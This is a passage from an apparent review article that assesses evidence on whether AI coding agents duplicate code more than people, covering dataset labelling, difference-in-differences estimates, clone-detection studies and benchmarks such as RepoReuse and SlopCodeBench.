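A new clone is evidence of erosion only if the design requires that code to be in one place, for example through a rule that one function calculates all fees.

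### How researchers recognise an agent's work

Most studies of agents' pull requests use the AIDev dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching GitHub for marks that five agents leave (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). The table lists these marks and each agent's share of the 33,596 pull requests in the curated part of the dataset. The shares are calculated from counts in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026).

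| Agent | Identifying mark | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | branch name begins with `codex/` | 65% |
| GitHub Copilot | branch name begins with `copilot/`, and the account is Copilot's | 15% |
| Devin | the account is `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | 14% |
| Cursor | branch name begins with `cursor/` | 5% |
| Claude Code | text includes "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1% |

The current version of AIDev has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The curated part covers 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and adds commits, reviews and comments. An average over this part mostly describes Codex. The data end on 1 August 2025, so results from the dataset describe agents that are now more than a year old. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, from October 2026, still takes its pull requests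 from AIDev.

These marks are good at identifying agents that work openly but miss many others. For example, a developer can run an agent on a laptop, choose an ordinary branch name and commit the result under their own name. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used a longer series of checks: the branch name, then the account that opened the pull request, then who made its first commit, and then whether GitHub lists the account as a bot. For Claude, they also searched descriptions, comments and reviews for its usual signature. They covered ten agents and found several wrong labels and missing pull requests in AIDev. They still labelled a pull request "human" by default if none of the checks found an agent.

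Studies of whole projects need a date on which each project adopted an agent. He et al. use the first commit that touches a Cursor configuration file, such as `.cursorrules`. Larsen and Moghaddam use the earliest appearance of either a configuration file for one of five tools or a commit trailer, a line at the end of a commit message that can credit an agent as co-author. A configuration file shows that somebody set up the tool, but one contributor may have tried it for a week while the others ignored it. The estimated effect is therefore an average over heavy and light use.

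Even when an agent clearly wrote a commit, the clones in the repository may predate it. Uchoa and colleagues therefore ran NiCad on each commit and on its parent, the version just before it. They attributed a clone to the agent if the group of copies existed only in the later version, or if the agent's commit added another copy to an existing group.

This comparison rules out most old clones, but it can still overstate the agent's role. NiCad reports whole functions, even if the agent changed only one line. Suppose a person wrote two functions that are 32% different, just above the 30% threshold. If an agent edits a line in one of them and the difference falls to 29%, the pair appears as a new clone, although a person wrote nearly all of it. Checking which lines the agent added would reveal such cases.

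### Hidden AI use among the "human" controls

Comparing agents with people requires code that people wrote. The 6,628 "human" pull requests in the first AIDev study came from the same popular repositories as the agents' pull requests, and were ones that the searches had not attributed to an agent. Some of their authors had probably used an agent without leaving a trace that the searches could find, or pasted in code from ChatGPT.

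Undisclosed agent use makes the clone rates of agents' and people's pull requests look more alike. Suppose 12% of agents' pull requests contain a new clone, compared with 8% of people's. If a quarter of the pull requests labeled "human" came from agents, that group's measured rate would be 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 12% = 9%, and the apparent difference would be three percentage points instead of four.

Larsen and Moghaddam found signs of AI use in 8 of their 90 matched control projects, or 8.9%. They give a simple correction:

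true effect ≈ observed effect ÷ (1 − c)

where c is the share of controls that used AI. At 8.9%, this changes their main estimate by less than one percentage point. The correction assumes that AI affected those controls as much as it affected the adopters, and it counts only visible use. If half the controls used agents secretly, the true effect would be twice the observed one.

Hidden AI use would usually make the difference in duplication look smaller than it is. It could therefore explain why a study finds no difference, but it is not a good objection to a finding that agents duplicate more.

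He and colleagues point out that many of their control projects probably used autocomplete or chatbots, so their study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice, not the effect of using AI compared with using none. Agarwal and colleagues partly address this by separating projects with traces of earlier AI editors from those without, and comparing each group with similar controls. Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in most new GitHub projects, so code written without AI is becoming hard to find.

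### Difference-in-differences

Even with perfect labels, comparing agents' code with people's can mislead, because people may give agents different work than they do themselves. If agents get most of the routine features that resemble existing ones, their code will contain more clones for that reason. Comparing projects that use agents with projects that don't has a similar flaw, because the projects that adopted agents may already have been larger or busier.

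Difference-in-differences avoids part of this problem by comparing changes. Here are some invented averages for two groups of projects, six months apart:

| Duplicated lines | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted an agent | 8,000 | 10,400 | +2,400 |
| Similar projects that did not | 6,000 | 6,800 | +800 |

Comparing the two groups after adoption gives a difference of 3,600 lines, but 2,000 of those were there before. Looking only at the adopters gives 2,400, but the other projects also gained 800 without an agent. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

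(10,400 − 8,000) − (6,800 − 6,000) = 1,600

The 1,600 lines are the agent's effect only if, without the agent, the adopters would on average have changed by the same amount as the other projects. This is the parallel-trends assumption, and it allows the groups to start at different levels. If the adopters were about to build a large new feature and would have added 2,000 duplicated lines anyway, the agent caused only 400 of the 2,400, but the calculation still gives 1,600.

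Nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without the agent, so researchers look for indirect evidence that they would have followed the same trend as the comparison projects. He and colleagues estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar estimated chance and used the same programming language, and tested whether the groups were already diverging before adoption. Larsen and Moghaddam ran a similar test and found no sign of earlier divergence. Agarwal and colleagues did find a few early differences in code complexity and static-analysis warnings, which they call concerning but not widespread enough to show a clear violation of the same-trend assumption.

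Such tests can't rule out the effect of another change that begins in the same month as the agent. If a new maintainer introduces an agent, reorganises the code and sets stricter review rules all at once, the calculation includes the effects of all three in its estimate of the agent's effect.

Projects also adopt agents at different times, which complicates the arithmetic. Suppose one project adopts in January and its agent is still adding clones in June, when a second project adopts. If the first serves as a control for the second, the calculation subtracts growth that an agent caused. All three studies therefore use a method by Borusyak and colleagues:

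1. Fit a model to the months without a known agent, which include every month for the controls and the earlier months for the adopters. The model estimates a usual level for each project and a common change for each month.
2. Use the model to predict what each adopter would have looked like in each month after adoption.
3. Average the gaps between the actual and predicted values.

The estimated effect also depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or in lines. All three studies take logarithms of their outcomes, which amounts to comparing percentage changes. In the example, duplicated lines grew by 30% in the adopters and by 13.3% in the other projects, so the agent's effect is 1.30 ÷ 1.133, or an increase of about 15%. In plain counts, the adopters ended with 10,400 lines instead of an expected 8,800, an increase of 18%. The first calculation assumes that without the agent, the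 adopters would have grown by the same percentage as the other projects, and the second assumes that they would have added the same number of lines. When the groups start at different levels, both assumptions can be true only if duplication would not have changed without the agent.

### Counts and densities

The same example can also show no effect. If the adopters' code grew from 100,000 to 130,000 lines and the other projects' code from 75,000 to 85,000, duplication density is 8% in both groups, before and after. Yet the adopters have 2,400 more duplicated lines to maintain, which is 1,600 more than the other projects added.

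Density can also rise without any new duplication. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines, of which 8,000 are duplicated. If an agent deletes 10,000 unique lines, density rises from 8% to 8.9%, though the deletion could be a sensible clean-up of unused code.

The same issue arises with architectural smells. Larsen and Moghaddam found that smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% after projects adopted agents, but because the code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells hardly changed. They recommend estimating the effects on the count and on code size separately whenever a tool might affect both.

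The duplication density of the whole program also responds slowly to new code. If 12% of the 30,000 new lines were duplicated, the overall density would rise only from 8% to 8.9%, although the density in the new code would be 1.5 times that in the old. Measuring new code separately, as SonarQube can, would show the change clearly.

The number of duplicated lines better reflects the maintenance burden, because each copy must be kept consistent with the others. The density of duplication in new code better reflects how carefully an agent writes each line. The number of duplicated lines per completed task is better than either for comparing an agent with a person doing the same work, but only if their tasks are similarly difficult. Suppose a person builds a feature in 100 lines, 8 of them duplicated, and an agent builds the same feature in 300 lines, 24 of them duplicated. The density is 8%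 in both cases, but the agent has left three times as much duplicated code.

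## Do agents duplicate more than people in real projects?

Researchers disagree about whether agents duplicate more than people in real projects. Huang and colleagues scored agents' pull requests as nearly twice as redundant as people's, while He and colleagues found no clear change in duplication after projects adopted Cursor. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Agents may well reimplement short existing functions more often than people do, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one repository. The evidence about long copied blocks is better and suggests that their share of the code rises slightly, if at all, with agent use.

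### Rewritten functions in one repository

Huang and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and by people in crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents and the repository with the most pull requests in AIDev. They gave each of 617 pull requests a Max Redundancy Score, the highest similarity between any function it adds and any function already in the repository. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

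Both averages are oddly low. A large repository usually has at least one function that somewhat resembles a new one, so most scores should be well above 0.15. The averages may be low because many pull requests add no function and were scored as zero. The formula gives no value for these pull requests because there is nothing to compare, and Huang and colleagues don't explain whether they counted them as zero or left them out.

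How pull requests that add no functions were scored could account for the whole result. Suppose they counted as zero, and pull requests with new functions averaged 0.6 for both agents and people. The published averages would then mean that 48% of agents' pull requests added a function, compared with 26% of people's. Agents would look nearly twice as redundant even though their functions resembled existing code no more closely than people's did.

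The comparison also doesn't adjust for pull request size, and larger pull requests tend to score higher. Agents scored higher mainly between 0.3 and 0.8, and a score of 0.5 could mean a duplicate or just two functions that handle the same data. The result is a reason to suspect that agents reimplement existing functions more than people do, but the comparison needs to be repeated in other repositories, using only pull requests that add functions.

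Huang and colleagues also studied reviewers' reactions by running an emotion classifier on review comments from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects, excluding comments by bots. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's were more often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. Huang and colleagues infer that reviewers check whether an agent's code works and overlook the duplication.

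That inference goes well beyond the data. The paper doesn't check whether redundant pull requests got different comments from others, and it calculates redundancy only for crewAI. A reviewer could notice a duplicate without showing any emotion, since a comment such as "we already have a function for this" would probably count as neutral. People may also be less likely to get angry with a machine.

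Farrag (2026) provides more relevant evidence in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, which measured how often reviewers name existing code that the pull request doesn't touch. A program matched the names in 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories against the code as it was before each change. It found references to untouched code in 6.5% of comments. These references were more common in larger repositories, which have more existing code to overlook.

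People's pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories showed a similar pattern. Agents received slightly more of these comments, but the difference was just within the range Farrag had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The program misses many references, and reviewers name existing code for reasons other than reuse. Still, the small difference suggests that either agents don't overlook existing functions much more often than people do, or reviewers miss many of the duplicates.

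### A rise since 2023 without a control group

The largest reported increase in duplication comes from GitClear, a company that sells measurements of developers' work. Its 2026 report with GitKraken, a maker of programming tools, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), the report found that duplication rose 81% from its level before AI, moved code fell 70%, and a measure of how often new commits call other functions fell 35%.

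A duplicate in the report is at least five repeated lines in a row, so it can be too short for SonarQube to count. GitClear (2024) defines moved code as lines that a programmer cuts and pastes into a new file, or into a new function in the same file. Programmers often do this when they turn existing code into a shared function, so GitClear treats a fall in moved code as a fall in reuse.

The report compares recent code with older code and has no control group. *Agent or Human?* (2026) warns that comparing agents' commits with older human commits could wrongly attribute a broader change in practice to agents, so it uses human commits from the same repositories and period. Claude Code and Copilot changed more lines per file than people did, while Cursor showed no clear difference.

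According to LeadDev's account of the 2026 report, only a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. If the other three quarters duplicated code at the old rate and all commits were the same size, the AI-assisted ones would have to duplicate code at 4.2 times the old rate to produce an 81% rise. A lower rate would be enough if AI-assisted commits are larger, which seems likely. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 34% of agents' commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of people's. Some of the rise may also come from unrecorded AI use or from changes unrelated to AI.

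Falling shares also need careful interpretation, because a share can fall while the amount stays the same. According to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. Suppose a team used to change 100 lines a day and move 25 of them. If it now changes 250 lines a day and still moves 25, the share falls to 10%. Higher output can't explain the rise in copied code as easily, because writing more code doesn't by itself increase the share that is copied.

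The size of the increase also depends heavily on how duplication is defined. LeadDev reports an eightfold increase during 2024, in the same earlier data, in blocks of five or more lines that duplicate adjacent code. The share of copied code only about doubled over four years.

GitClear has a commercial interest in persuading managers to measure code quality. Outsiders can't check the private repositories in its data, but studies based on GitHub leave out private code. GitClear has also published results that favour AI, such as a January 2026 finding that heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much durable code as non-users. It cautioned that this partly reflects who uses AI most, and the same problem affects any comparison of duplication between users and non-users. The rise in duplication is probably real under the company's definition, but nobody can tell from these figures how much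 of it agents caused.

### Projects before and after adopting agents

He and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues did use control groups. Both teams used difference-in-differences and measured duplication density with SonarQube. The intervals in this table follow from the standard errors they report:

| Projects | Adopters | Controls | Change in density | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | 806 | 1,380 | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
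| Adopted an agent, with no trace of an AI editor | 401 | 606 | +7.9% | −1% to +18% |
| Adopted an agent after an AI editor | 117 | 73 | −0.9% | −11% to +11% |

The changes are relative, so a 7% rise would take a density of 8% to about 8.6%. None of the three estimates is statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out an effect. Weighting them by their precision gives an average rise of about 5%, with an interval from roughly zero to 11%. This average is rough because the samples may share some projects. It suggests that a small increase is more likely than a decrease, and that a doubling of duplication across whole programs is very unlikely.

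However, a whole program's clone density changes slowly as new code is added. If agents wrote 7% of its lines and duplicated code at twice the usual rate, the density would rise by only 7%.

In some projects, agents also wrote too few of the pull requests to affect total duplication much. Projects that already used an AI editor had medians of 740 pull requests overall and 37 from agents. An agent that wrote one pull request in twenty would hardly change the whole program's duplication density, whatever it wrote. In projects with no trace of an AI editor, the medians were 122 and 28, so an effect should be easier to see there. He et al. note that projects that used Cursor heavily may have had modest increases in duplication.

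Both teams found much larger rises in cognitive complexity, a SonarQube measure of how hard code is to follow, than in duplication. In the study by He and colleagues, complexity rose by 41.6% after projects adopted Cursor. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the main risk is complex code rather than copying. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because complexity is a total that tends to grow with the program, while duplication density is a share. When He and colleagues used a second model that accounts more fully for each program's growth, the rise in complexity fell to 9%. That is close to their estimate for duplication, though the complexity result is statistically significant.

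The averages may also hide differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the second group in the table by whether each project had committed instructions or settings for AI tools. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without such files and by 27% in projects with them. The paper's main results concern complexity and warnings, but duplication could plausibly follow the same pattern, since an instruction file can list helpers for an agent to reuse. The files may not be the cause of the difference, because careful teams are probably more likely to write them.

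### Clones in agents' pull requests

Uchoa and colleagues ran NiCad on 7,851 merged pull requests by agents and found new clones in 497 of them (6.3%). Some of these clones disappeared before the merge, so fewer pull requests left a clone behind. Of the clones the team confirmed by hand, 29% were Type-1, 25% Type-2 and 46% Type-3. Agents therefore copy some code word for word, but the study doesn't measure how this compares with rewriting, because the team left out Type-4 clones.

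Uchoa and colleagues conclude that agents largely mirror people, but the similarity concerns the mix of clone types and how long clones last within a pull request. They compared their results with an earlier study of people's pull requests and did not measure any human pull requests themselves, so there is no human baseline for the 6.3%.

Sousa, Uchoa and colleagues (2026) studied both people and agents in *An Empirical Study of Code Clone Genealogies in Human–AI Collaborative Development*. They chose six projects in which each group had contributed a substantial share of the merged pull requests, and traced clone lineages, the histories of groups of copies across versions. They attributed 300 of the 350 lineages to people and 50 to agents. How strongly this suggests that people duplicate more depends on how the team decided who had introduced each clone.

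Sousa and colleagues took the last commit from each of 989 merged pull requests, put these snapshots in date order and searched them with NiCad. They then attributed each clone lineage to the author of the pull request in which it first appeared. The procedure skips changes made between snapshots, and they acknowledge that this leaves the histories incomplete. If a person copied a function outside the sampled pull requests and the next snapshot came from an agent's pull request, the clone could be attributed to the agent. An agent's clone could equally be attributed to a person.

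Clones that already existed at the start could be a bigger problem. The first snapshot of an old project contains years of accumulated clones, and all of them "first appear" there. Unless the team removed them, which the paper doesn't mention, they all count as the work of whoever wrote the first sampled pull request. The results by project look suspiciously like this:

| Project | Human pull requests | Agent pull requests | Lineages attributed to people | Lineages attributed to agents |
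|---|---|---|---|---|
| airbyte | 150 | 109 | 61 | 4 |
| aspire | 77 | 105 | 37 | 1 |
| flexile | 120 | 161 | 46 | 2 |
| marimo | 44 | 31 | 13 | 37 |
| mlflow | 55 | 75 | 114 | 5 |
| testfx | 27 | 35 | 29 | 1 |
| Total | 473 | 516 | 300 | 50 |

In five projects, people account for at least 94% of the lineages. In marimo, agents account for 74%, although they wrote fewer pull requests than people did. This pattern would be expected if most clones were there from the start and the first sampled pull request was written by a person in those five projects and by an agent in marimo. It could also have other causes, such as a single agent pull request that added many clones to marimo at once. Listing the lineages already present in each project's first snapshot would settle whether the first explanation is right.

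The paper also gives inconsistent counts of pull requests. Its text gives 516 from people and 473 from agents, while its table gives the reverse. The table's rows add up to its totals, so the text probably has the two numbers swapped. The error makes little difference to the result, since people introduced 0.63 lineages per pull request and agents 0.10 using the table's totals, compared with 0.58 and 0.11 using the text's. Removing the clones that existed at the start could change the result much more, so the 300 to 50 split is weak evidence that people duplicate more than agents.

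The study is more informative about whether later changes keep clones consistent. In clone lineages attributed to people, agents made 81 changes and people made 125, and about 44% of each group's changes kept all the copies consistent. Agents were therefore no better than people at updating every copy, although they should be if they search a repository more thoroughly. Some of the differences between copies may have been deliberate.

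People made 33 of the 37 changes to lineages attributed to agents, but 30 of those were in marimo. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a larger study of agents' code in general, similarly attributes 87.7% of 2,070 later modifications to people, or 83.7% when commits that credit an agent as co-author also count as agent changes. So if an agent's code contains an unnoticed duplicate, a person will probably have to keep it consistent.

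### Deleting less code

Removing duplication usually means deleting lines, which agents seem to do less than people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The comparison uses Cliff's delta, which considers every possible pair of one human and one agent pull request. It is the share of pairs in which the human figure is higher minus the share in which the agent figure is higher.

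The delta was 0.45 for deleted lines and 0.28 for added lines. This means a randomly chosen human pull request deletes more lines than a randomly chosen agent one about 72% of the time, and adds more about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their wider Python sample. Agents added an average of 23.8 lines per changed file and removed 16.6, a net gain of about seven lines. People added an average of 23.0 and removed 25.5, a net loss of two or three lines. But the difference in removed lines was not statistically significant.

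Agents may delete less because maintainers keep large clean-ups for themselves and give agents small additions. Neither study matched pull requests by task, so deleting less doesn't prove that agents leave duplicates behind. But if agents rarely remove old code, duplicates will tend to accumulate, whoever adds them, unless somebody asks for a clean-up.

### Why the results differ

The table sorts the results by the kind of clone each method can detect:

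| Study | Detectable clones | Unit | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 report covered by LeadDev | Mainly Type-1, five or more lines | Code changes | Earlier code | +81% |
| He and colleagues | Mainly Type-1, long blocks | Share of all lines | Matched projects | +7.0%, not significant |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mainly Type-1, long blocks | Share of all lines | Matched projects | +7.9% and −0.9%, neither significant |
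| Uchoa and colleagues | Types 1–3, six or more lines | Merged pull requests | None | Clones in 6.3% |
| Sousa and colleagues | Types 1–3, six or more lines | Clone lineages | People in the same projects | 50 of 350 from agents |
| Huang and colleagues | Similar functions, including Type-4 | Highest similarity per pull request | People in the same repository | 0.287 against 0.153 |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | None | Deleted lines per pull request | People's pull requests | Agents delete fewer |

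The lending library's `late_charge` could raise a pull request's Max Redundancy Score, but the other measures would miss it. It is too short for the SonarQube and NiCad settings, and it doesn't repeat five lines of `overdue_fee`. Agents could therefore reimplement many small functions while the density of long copied blocks stayed almost the same. This would reconcile Huang and colleagues' result with the studies of whole projects, but it depends on the crewAI scores being reliable.

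Agarwal and colleagues report that lines added per month rose by 77% in the agent-adopting projects with no trace of an AI editor. The number of duplicated lines in these projects could therefore have risen sharply even if their density did not change.

Developers may also give agents more of the tasks that tend to lead to duplication. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found that developers use agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks. They also compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. Most differences were small, and the agents' pull requests were no more likely to introduce bugs.

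Results may also depend on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five agents with a matched human baseline and found that maintainers reverted Codex's about half as often as people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than people's, but OpenHands's commits 34% more often. Duplication could vary just as much between agents, and an average would then mostly reflect which agents are in the sample. However, a low revert rate is not evidence of low duplication, because developers have little reason to revert a redundant function that works.

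Most of the clone data come from 2024 and 2025, and agents have become far more capable since then. A better agent may find `overdue_fee` before writing its own version. But people also give better agents larger tasks and check their work less closely, so duplication could have risen or fallen. Farrag's sample runs to September 2026 and includes recent agents, but it measures what reviewers noticed rather than how much the agents duplicated.

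## How duplication grows when agents extend their own code

In real projects, people choose which tasks to give an agent, and nobody has a list of the existing functions the agent should have used. A benchmark can solve both problems by giving every agent the same tasks and using a reference solution to show which functions could be reused. It can also include a series of tasks in the same code, which shows what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier work. The main drawback is that people rarely do the benchmark's tasks, so the results are little help in judging whether agents do worse than people.

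### Tasks with known reuse targets

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 task chains in five Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. Each chain has five turns, and in each turn the agent has to write a new module with three functions. Its code stays in the repository between turns, but the agent starts each turn in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones.

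Ma and colleagues automated the writing of the tasks:

1. A program maps which functions in the library call which others.
2. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, follows the map from one internal function to the next and collects a few that could support a single task. From turn 2 onwards, it starts from the previous turn's code.
3. The model writes a description of the desired behaviour, a reference solution that calls the collected functions, and test inputs. The description never names the library functions.
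4. A program runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs, and rejects the task if the solution doesn't really use the collected functions or if an empty solution passes.

The reuse targets are the functions that the reference solution calls. From turn 2 on, each turn averages 1.9 targets from the original library and 2.4 from the agent's earlier turns. The agent has to find the library functions by reading the code, because Ma and colleagues delete the library's tests and revision history. Its own earlier functions are much easier to find, since the task description lists them and encourages their reuse.

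The two main measures are

reuse rate = targets that the new code calls ÷ all targets
recall = targets that the agent reads during the turn ÷ all targets

Ma and colleagues calculate recall and reuse rate separately for library functions and for the agent's own. Recall here is the share of target functions the agent read, not the share of clones a detector found. A function counts as read if the agent opened even one line of its body. Suppose a turn has four targets, and the agent reads all four but calls only two. Recall is 100% and the reuse rate is 50%, so the agent found the other two functions but did not use them. If it had never opened them, it would have failed at exploration instead.

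A target counts as re-implemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. Python's built-in functions don't count, and the rule covers only targets that call at least three other functions. For example, suppose the lending library had a function `send_reminders` that calls `open_loans`, `is_overdue`, `reminder_text`, `send_email` and `record_sent`. New code that calls four of these five, but not `send_reminders`, would count as a re-implementation.

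The rule can detect copies that look quite different from the original, but it misses small self-contained functions. `overdue_fee` calls only the built-ins `max` and `min`, so an agent could write it again in every turn without affecting the count. The rule can also flag code that uses the same helpers for a different purpose, and Ma and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

### What changed over five turns

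Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each in two harnesses. One of these, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing. The table averages the eight combinations, which add up to 3,000 turns:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
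| Own targets reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a re-implementation so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Pass rates barely moved over the same turns, according to Ma and colleagues, so the tests gave no sign of the growing duplication.

Although the agents read less as the turns went on, they reused library functions almost as often at the end as at the start. At turn 5 they called at least a quarter of the library targets without having read them in that turn. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents had seen calls to these functions in their own earlier modules. If so, reading less is partly a sensible way to save effort, though an agent that copies a call without reading the function may misunderstand what the function does.

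The agents' failure to reuse their own functions is harder to defend, because every combination read at least 98.9% of these targets. Reuse still fell by 8 to 24 percentage points between turn 2 and turn 5. In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function at turn 4 that centres numbers within categories. The turn 5 task asked for summaries of centred values and listed that function. The agent read the function's source in full but wrote the centring logic again. Its solution passes all ten tests in 262 lines, while the reference solution calls the existing function and passes them in 68.

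An agent may sometimes have a good reason to rewrite its own function. Agents passed every test in only 28% to 72% of turns, depending on the combination, and a chain continues after a failed turn with the faulty code still in place. Because the instructions forbid changes to existing files, an agent that notices a bug in its earlier function can't fix it there, and writing a new version may be the best option. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash passed the most tests and also reused the most code, which fits this explanation, but a stronger model might simply do better at both. Calculating reuse only for functions that passed their tests would help settle this.

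The rise in re-implementation from 13.8% to 50.8% also needs careful reading. The figure is cumulative, so a chain with one re-implementation at turn 1 still counts at turn 5. If every turn carried the same 13.8% risk, the share of chains affected by turn 5 would be

1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ = 52%

which is almost exactly what Ma and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence that duplicates accumulate, but not that agents become more likely to re-implement code as a chain goes on. In a real project, an agent could also merge duplicates later, which RepoReuse doesn't allow.

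The choice of model affected library reuse more than the choice of harness did. Reuse ranged from 49% for Qwen3.7-plus to 76% for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. Switching harnesses changed reuse by seven percentage points for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and by less than two for the other models.

### Failing to find code and choosing not to use it

Ma and colleagues then ran Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode and varied the information in the task description about the agent's earlier turns. An interface here means a function's name, inputs, return value and behaviour, without its code.

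| Information about earlier turns | Own targets reused | Chains with a re-implementation by turn 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Showing the agent the full source code of its functions made no difference to how much it reused them, so difficulty finding them probably wasn't the main reason it rewrote them. The agent seems to have chosen to write new code, perhaps because it treated the old source as material to adapt rather than import.

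The list of interfaces came with a sentence encouraging reuse and the source code did not, so the experiment doesn't show that the list itself works better. All three versions included a general instruction to reuse existing modules where it made sense. The increase from 30% to 68% could have come from the list, the extra sentence or both. Adding the same sentence to the source-code version would separate their effects. A small change to the prompt still more than doubled reuse, so the agent's preference for new code is not fixed.

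Reuse fell only in the version with the list, from 82.9% at turn 2 to 58.9% at turn 5. In the other two versions, it stayed near 30%. At least for this model, the decline may therefore mean that the list became less effective as it grew longer.

However, with the list, the agent opened only 13.5 files per turn instead of 27.7, and its reuse of library functions was 50.5% instead of 58.9%. An incomplete list can apparently lead an agent to overlook functions that are not on it. An instruction file for the lending library that mentioned `reminder_text` but not `overdue_fee` might have the same effect.

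### Longer solutions and missed dependencies

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger tasks. It takes 112 tasks from sequences of pull requests, university programming courses and published research code, and splits each into units that build on one another, for example by calling a function that another unit introduced. The best combination of model and agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 25% of the tasks.

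Even when agents solved a unit, their code was much longer than the reference solution. Their plans also left out many of the dependencies between units. The table scores the plans with F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Harness | F1 for planned dependencies | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| Codex | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.58 | 1.83 |
| OpenHands | 0.39 | 2.31 |
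| SWE-agent | 0.37 | 2.36 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.27 | 2.54 |

Across all six harnesses, those whose plans missed more also produced longer code. An agent that doesn't notice that a unit builds on an earlier one may well write the earlier code again. However, the extra lines could be comments or error checks rather than duplicates. Six harnesses are also too few to establish a cause, and better harnesses may just do better on both measures.

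### SlopCodeBench and its two measures

RepoReuse specifies which module the agent should create and which functions to put in it, while SlopCodeBench leaves the design to the agent. SlopCodeBench has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a longer specification and must extend the program it already wrote, so a poor early design decision can cause problems later. For example, one problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and a later one adds searches for patterns in the code's structure. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests.

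The benchmark's website, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, defines two measures of quality:

erosion = complexity mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ complexity mass of all functions
verbosity = lines that are clones or match a wasteful pattern ÷ all lines

Complexity here means cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of branches plus one. A function's complexity mass is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each, and one function with a complexity of 21 and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 4 × 4 = 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one has a mass of 21 × 10 = 210. Erosion is 210 ÷ 370, or 57%. If an agent splits the large function into four equal parts, each has a complexity of 6, and erosion falls to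 zero even though the program has the same branches.

This erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in a few complicated functions. It differs from architectural erosion because it requires no intended architecture and does not count forbidden dependencies. The agent's change to the lending library would not raise it, because `late_charge` has only one branch. Verbosity is closer to duplication, but it also includes lines that match wasteful patterns, such as finding the larger of two numbers by hand instead of calling `max`.

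The first 15 models tested included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Erosion rose during a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. Duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%, so duplication accounts for nearly all the increase in verbosity.

For example, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the `main` function of forge, a program that manages computing resources, from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard parser for command-line options. The last had a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had its own copy of the same two branches. A detector that compares whole functions would miss these copies.

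### Comparison with human-maintained projects

The benchmark's makers applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, using up to 30 commits from each project's history:

| | Agents | Human-maintained projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rises | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rises | 75.5% | 68% |
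| Change in erosion per step | +0.026 | +0.005 |
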